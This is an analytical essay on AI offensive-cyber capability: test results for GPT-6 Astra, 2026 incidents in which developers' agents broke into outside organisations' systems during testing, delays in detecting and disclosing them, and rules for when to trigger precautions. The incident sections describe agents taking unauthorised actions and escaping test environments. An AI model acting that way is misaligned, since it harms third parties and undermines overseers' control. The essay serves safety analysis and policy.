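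Testing can also lag behind capability when the testers are competent and quick. According to Diario TI, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. But OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and that model could already solve the range. AISI's prediction about 2026 may therefore have been wrong before anyone ran the test. OpenAI had by then rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so people already knew it was unusually capable, but they did not learn that it could take over this kind of network without help until nearly three months after its release.

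### The same two models on other tests

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out only about two months apart. The security firm Irregular also tested both on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 challenges (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%). Irregular also used CyScenarioBench, which has ten long scenarios, and its Atomic Challenges, which test narrower skills.

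Percentages are hard to compare across these tests because a model that scores 80% has less room to improve than one that scores 15%. The last column of the table therefore uses odds, which are the number of successes per failure. A model that goes from 50% to 75% has tripled its odds, from one success per failure to three.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
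| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 10 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Atomic Challenges, Evasion | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | |
| ExploitBench, June–August flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 |
| The same, with GPT-5.6 Sol's looser limits | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9 |
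| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |

Comparisons of the same two models show anything from no change to an elevenfold change. ExploitBench shows how much of this variation can come from the test itself. On the original version, GPT-6 Astra gained 21.5 points and reached the maximum, so nobody can tell from that score how much further its ability extends. OpenAI was also concerned that the models had learned about the older flaws in that version during training. On recent flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 3.4 times as high after allowing for the turn limit. A reader could describe the same improvement as an increase of about a quarter, a tripling or a sevenfold increase, depending on which scores they compared.

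Other differences probably reflect uneven progress. Scores on Irregular's Evasion tasks barely changed, even though scores in the other two Atomic categories rose to 100%. There are only 22 Atomic Challenges, so a small improvement in evasion could have been missed. But this is one of the few tests here that bears on avoiding human defenders, which Zero Energy left out. A model could get much better at moving through an undefended network without getting better at evading the people defending one.

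Irregular's difficulty levels are a poor guide to the order in which models gain abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular set the levels by predicted difficulty, and its predictions evidently didn't match what was difficult for the models. A forecaster who waited for a model to master the Medium challenges before worrying would have missed its progress on the Hard ones.

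The change from total failure to total success on Zero Energy is compatible with the more moderate rise on FrontierCyber. Suppose there are 100 company networks, each with its own skill level above which a model always breaks in and below which it always fails. If a new model can break into 38 of them, up from 15, the result changes from certain failure to certain success on 23 networks and stays the same on the other 77. Testers with only one network would see either a complete change or none, depending on which network they had. Zero Energy also had no planned route, so testers had no ready-made list of steps for measuring partial progress. The Last Ones had such a list, and its completion rate also passed through intermediate values before getting close to certainty.

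Much of the apparent suddenness on Zero Energy therefore comes from scoring one difficult target as all or nothing. Some of the change would remain on any reasonable measure, because GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges and more than doubled the average success rate on the long scenarios. It is harder to establish whether that was a capability jump. Irregular compares only two models on the same version of FrontierCyber, and two points can't show whether progress has departed from a trend. AISI's mistaken prediction is better evidence of a jump, but it is only one forecast about one network.

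It is also unclear from the tests how well GPT-6 Astra performs against the strongest defences. Irregular found that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", and neither model solved an Elite challenge. But OpenAI reported successes against hardened browsers and operating systems, and AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network. The three organisations may mean different things by "hardened", a word that also appears in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

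### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC, which is responsible for British cybersecurity, accepted AISI's result at once. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, to accompany AISI's findings. Waiting for acceptance can be the longer part of the recognition lag, but here there was almost no wait. It probably helped that the NCSC had taken part in reviewing the range and so had little reason to dispute the test's fairness.

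According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh wrote that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, because many organisations have weaker security than the simulated one. This judgement about real companies is based on what the NCSC commonly sees, and could not have been drawn from the range alone.

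Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He said they should take systems off the internet where possible, fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days, monitor continuously, and replace or disconnect old equipment they can't maintain. They should also keep tested backups and practise recovering from an attack. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but said it had become more urgent. Most of it would also help against human attackers, so organisations don't need to know exactly how capable the Astra models are before following it.

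AISI had tested the models without safeguards, and Haigh also considered when attackers might get that ability. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to Help Net Security, Haigh used a lag of 4 to 6 months and expected open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027, one to four months after AISI published its results.

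## Deciding when to act if the crossing cannot be seen

A developer that can't tell when a crossing will happen still has to choose what will trigger its precautions. It can wait for an incident, start them at a fixed distance below the threshold, or start them as soon as its tests fail to rule out a crossing.

### How long it took to notice the incidents of 2026

Waiting for an incident before acting works only if people notice the incident. In 2026, AI agents that developers were training, testing or using for internal research broke into the systems of several outside organisations.

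| Incident | When it happened | Developer learned of it | Developer told those affected | Developer's role became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | late September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
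| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September |
| Google, three companies | May | late July | undated | 18 September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. On this account, which is OpenAI's own, nearly all of the delay in telling Hugging Face came before OpenAI knew it was responsible, although the title of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* suggests that OpenAI was slow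 to pass on what it knew. OpenAI's technical report and an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research appeared on 26 August, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes, more than six weeks after the attack began.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow both to learn of the breach and to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. The company then took at least another 29 days to email the agency that runs the portal. The email went to a public inbox that the agency's staff checked once a day. The staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about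 it on 19 September, 93 days after the breach.

Anthropic took much longer to find its incidents than to report them. It began reviewing old test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents the next day, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The review covered about 141,000 runs but missed another set, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR. That set contained the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

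Google learned of its incidents from Irregular, the firm running the tests, but disclosed them only about seven weeks later, when The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google's reason, reported in The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, was that the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised its mistake. OpenAI also chose not to disclose another incident until Reuters reported it, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

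Better monitoring helps a developer learn of an incident sooner, but a reporting rule is needed for others to hear of it sooner. OpenAI published such a rule on 16 September, with deadlines of six or twelve working days for simpler cases. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. This deadline is the loosest because publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers, but it applies to the cases that outsiders most need to know about.

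These lags are probably shorter than usual. Anthropic started its review because of the Hugging Face case, and Irregular alerted Google after that case became public, so both lags might have been longer if Hugging Face had missed the attack. The table also leaves out any incidents that nobody has found yet, which will have the longest lags.

The lags are also measured from an incident rather than from when a model crossed a threshold. A model could be above a dangerous threshold for months before it, or someone using it, did anything visible. An incident also does not necessarily mean that a model has crossed one. Anthropic reported that its models had needed only basic techniques in its first three incidents, and it blamed the way it had run the tests more than the models.

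### Whether incidents would give enough warning

*Will there be warning shots?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, gives several reasons not to rely on incidents as warnings. Early signs are easy to dismiss because they come from contrived experiments or go only slightly beyond what people have already seen. A disaster too large to dismiss would probably involve a system much weaker than superhuman AI, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

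The page also gives reasons to doubt that a large shock would lead to a sensible response. Governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19, even though a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic. When a shock does produce drastic action, the action may be one that people already wanted to take. The page's example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Iraq had not carried out.

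In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to appear first where little is at stake, because organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well only until it gained enough power, but consider this an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with the help of AI.

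This argument depends on organisations controlling what their systems can reach. The incidents of 2026 partly fit it, because the agents misbehaved in tests and internal work, and nobody has reported serious damage. But Anthropic wrongly believed that its tests were cut off from the internet, so it misjudged how much harm they could cause. The argument is also weak for deliberate misuse, since criminals don't wait for a model to do well on minor tasks before using it for serious ones.

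The website's page, from August 2025, describes the response to earlier warning signs as a "collective shrug". The response in 2026 was stronger. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, before it had found any incident. It also paused higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By September it had resumed most of that training. O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that more than 1,100 staff at AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* links the run of incidents to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario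 Amodei, for an industry-wide slowdown. Incidents can therefore prompt action within weeks, at least from developers. Governments move more slowly. The Australian government, for example, plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

People are more likely to act on an incident if they can trace its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driverless cars, where investigators can usually link a crash to the product, with social media, where researchers still dispute the harms. Cruise, a driverless-car company, lost its licence after safety problems. Break-ins can usually be traced too, because they leave records. An epidemic would be much harder to trace to an AI system, since investigators might never learn who started it or what help they had.

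Even if minor incidents are more common than serious ones, a serious one may come first. Suppose minor incidents are three times as frequent and both kinds happen at random. The first incident then has a one in four chance of being serious. If people notice only a quarter of the minor incidents, the chance that a serious one comes before any minor one they notice rises to 57%. A developer that intends to rely on incidents as warnings therefore has to look for them actively. Anthropic did so only after another company's announcement.

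### Starting at a fixed distance below the threshold

A developer can instead begin its precautions while its models are still some distance below the threshold. This distance, the margin, has to cover all the growth that could occur before the precautions are ready. In the worst case, a model tests just below the starting point today, the developer doesn't test again for T months, and it then needs L months to respond. If capability doubles every d months, it can grow in that time by a factor of

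2<sup>(T+L)/d</sup>.

The developer therefore has to start at the threshold divided by this factor.

In the opening hypothetical timeline, the company needed five months to install its precautions. If it tested monthly, T + L would be six months. The table gives its margin for that and other testing intervals, using AISI's older and newer doubling times for hacking tasks.

| Time between tests | Margin if capability doubles every 8 months | Margin if it doubles every 4.7 months |
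| --- | --- | --- |
| None (continuous testing) | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 month | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 5.1 |

If the threshold is the ability to do 32-hour tasks, a company that tests every month has to start installing its precautions when its AI can do 19-hour tasks on the slower trend, or 13-hour tasks on the faster one. Testing more often helps only up to a point, because installation still takes five months. If the company built its precautions in advance and needed only a month to switch them on, its margin on the faster trend would fall from 2.4 to 1.3.

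The margin can become too small if the trend speeds up. Suppose the company chooses a margin of 1.7 and the doubling time then drops from 8 months to 4.7. Models would cover the margin in about three and a half months, so the precautions could be ready up to two and a half months after the crossing. Even if a test caught a model exactly at the starting point, they would be about six weeks late. To avoid this, the company would need to notice the change quickly, but AISI took more than a year to revise its estimate.

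A larger margin would protect the company against some of this error. To allow for the doubling time being half of what it expects, the company has to square its margin, raising it from 1.7 to 2.8. But if the trend doesn't speed up, the precautions will be ready six or seven months before they are needed.

A single large step can make the margin too small even if the company knows the average trend exactly. With a margin of 2.4, the company begins its precautions once a model reaches about 42% of the threshold. If its best model is at 40% and the next is three times as capable, the next model will be at 120%. The company would have had no reason to act before that release, and would then be unprotected for five months.

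How often this happens depends on the size of the step s and the margin M. If s is larger than M, and the previous model was equally likely to be anywhere within one step of the threshold on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it was still below the starting point is

1 − log M/log s.

For a margin of 2.4, the chance that no model lands inside it is a little over a third for a fourfold step and 62% for a tenfold one. A developer that wants at least one model to land inside the margin therefore has to make the margin as large as the biggest step it expects.

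Testing a model during training can divide a large step into smaller ones. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in training methods. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from further tuning and better tools. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened this interval to six months. At fivefold growth a year, raw training compute takes about ten months to grow fourfold. Unlike a schedule based only on dates, though, the compute rule would have required a developer to test sooner if it suddenly began a much larger run. However, an ability could still go from absent to useful within one fourfold interval.

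In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to centre on Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safeguards. A written assessment can take account of things that a fixed testing interval can't, such as signs that the trend has broken. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because they can't compare a test date with a schedule.

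### Acting when nobody can rule out a crossing

OpenAI has used a rule for when to act that doesn't depend on knowing the trend. When its tests can't show that a model is below a threshold, it applies the safeguards for models above it. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for a model in that area. Several developers had taken similar precautions for biology the year before.

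OpenAI followed the same process with GPT-6 Astra at the next level. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the model reaching the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the definition, and it began releasing the model two days later. By acting on its doubts, OpenAI could start preparing 25 days before confirmation and nearly four months before AISI published the Zero Energy results.

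It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's caution came from the rating. OpenAI reports that it paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its controls. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter rules, and restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August. So part of the delay in Astra's development came from an incident that didn't involve Astra. Based on later tests, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. That is a reason to apply precautions during training and internal testing, because waiting until release would have been too late.

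OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards with each release since February, so it did not have to build them from nothing in only twenty-five days. In practice, preparing for the lower rating gave it a head start on the higher one. A developer that took its first serious precautions only for Critical models would have had much more to do in August.

The words "cannot rule out" leave a lot to the developer's judgement. No number of failed attempts can bring the plausible success rate down to zero, so a very cautious developer would never rule out a crossing, while a less cautious one could declare it unlikely after a few weak tests. To apply the trigger consistently, a developer has to say how much remaining doubt is acceptable.

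### How much doubt is enough to act on

The answer depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that a model is above the threshold. From here on, L stands for the loss to expect if the model is above it and nobody has taken precautions, rather than the response time, and C is the cost of the precautions. If they would prevent the whole loss, they are worth their cost when

p × L > C.

Suppose an unprotected release above the threshold would cause $2 billion of damage on average, and stricter filters would cost $30 million. The developer should then add the filters if p, the probability of a crossing, is above 30/2,000, or 1.5%, rather than wait until a crossing is more likely than not.

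A test result changes p by an amount that depends on the quality of the test. Imagine that the developer starts with a p of 20%, and that a model below the threshold always fails the test. With weak elicitation, a model above the threshold would also fail 30% of the time. If the model fails,

p = (0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%,

so the developer should still act. If elicitation were good enough that a model above the threshold would fail only 5% of the time, the same result would bring p down to 1.2%, and the developer could leave the filters off.

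Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question. Similarly, an existing model is either above a threshold or it isn't, and better tests can reduce the uncertainty. It can therefore make sense to take temporary precautions during testing, then drop or extend them once the results are in.

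Experts will often disagree about p. If half of a developer's advisers say 0.1%, half say 9.9%, and they are equally credible, the developer should use the average of 5%. Using the midpoint on a logarithmic scale instead would give about 1%, which is below the level at which the developer should act. The highest credible estimates therefore affect the decision greatly, so it's worth checking how well their supporters can defend them.

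The loss can be even harder to estimate. For anyone who thinks it could include human extinction, p × L exceeds almost any cost for almost any model, so the rule no longer helps decide when to act. It is more useful for comparing precautions that differ in cost. The results below are for the same $2 billion loss, assuming each precaution would prevent all of it on its own.

| Precaution | Cost | Worth taking if p is above |
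| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer monitoring | $1 million | 0.05% |
| Stricter filters | $30 million | 1.5% |
| Three-month delay | $300 million | 15% |

Cheap precautions can start very early, when a crossing still looks unlikely, while a long delay needs stronger evidence.

Real precautions prevent only part of the loss. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as separate filters and account monitoring, would have had to catch the rest. If stricter filters would prevent 80% of the damage, the developer in the example should add them when p is above 1.9%. If the developer has already taken other precautions, it should count only the loss that those would leave.

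The developer may also reach a different answer from the public, because it pays C but bears only part of L. If it would pay for a tenth of the damage, the filters are worth buying to the developer only when p is above 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies neglected safety because others bore the cost, until regulation made the companies bear it. Liability for damage or mandatory outside inspection could do the same for AI developers.

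### The cost of false alarms

A developer that always acted at a p of 1.5% would raise a false alarm more than 98% of the time, even if its estimates were perfectly calibrated. Acting would still be a good decision each time, given what the developer knew, but after several false alarms staff and customers may stop cooperating. If each false alarm led one in ten of the people who still took warnings seriously to stop doing so, only 59% would take them seriously after five. That loss of trust belongs in C, and is another reason to start with precautions that few people will notice.

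OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards for Astra would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. They could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks that don't appear to involve security. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Other defenders had to wait, and attackers could meanwhile keep looking for flaws those defenders might have fixed.

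Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions of this kind could backfire, because determined attackers can train their own AI tools while defenders go without. The rule can include this cost. If the filters in the example also delayed repairs that would have prevented $20 million of damage, C would rise to $50 million. With filters that prevent 80% of the loss, the developer should then act when p is above about 3%, twice the original figure but still low. The objection would justify dropping the filters altogether only if holding defenders back did more damage than the filters prevented.

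Restrictions on one company's model also stop helping once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. The NCSC expected freely downloadable models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities four to six months after the Astra models' release. The developer should therefore include in L only the damage its precautions would prevent before then. This makes long and expensive restrictions harder to justify, but a few months can be enough for organisations to fix their most exposed systems.

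### Preparing without a threshold

Since model-level restrictions are temporary and imperfect, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browsers that block malicious websites and employees who have learned to recognise fraud have more context. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on screening orders for the materials needed to make a weapon.

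These defences work against models from any developer, including untested ones. Like the NCSC's advice after Zero Energy, they don't require anyone to know when a crossing happens.

But defenders also need time. Services Australia had security staff on duty around the clock, but it still took five days to take its portal offline. Replacing old equipment across thousands of companies could take years, much longer than a developer needs to put filters in place, so defenders may have to start while the threat still looks distant. They also can't strengthen everything at once. A forecast that models will become good at attacking company networks before they can help much with biological weapons can help defenders decide what to protect first, even if both dates are uncertain.

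Better defences also raise the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want measurements of the balance between attack and defence in each field, not just of attacking ability. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a company could delay the crossing by 4.7 months if it doubled the ability an attacker needs to break in. That is almost as long as the developer in the example needed to install its precautions.
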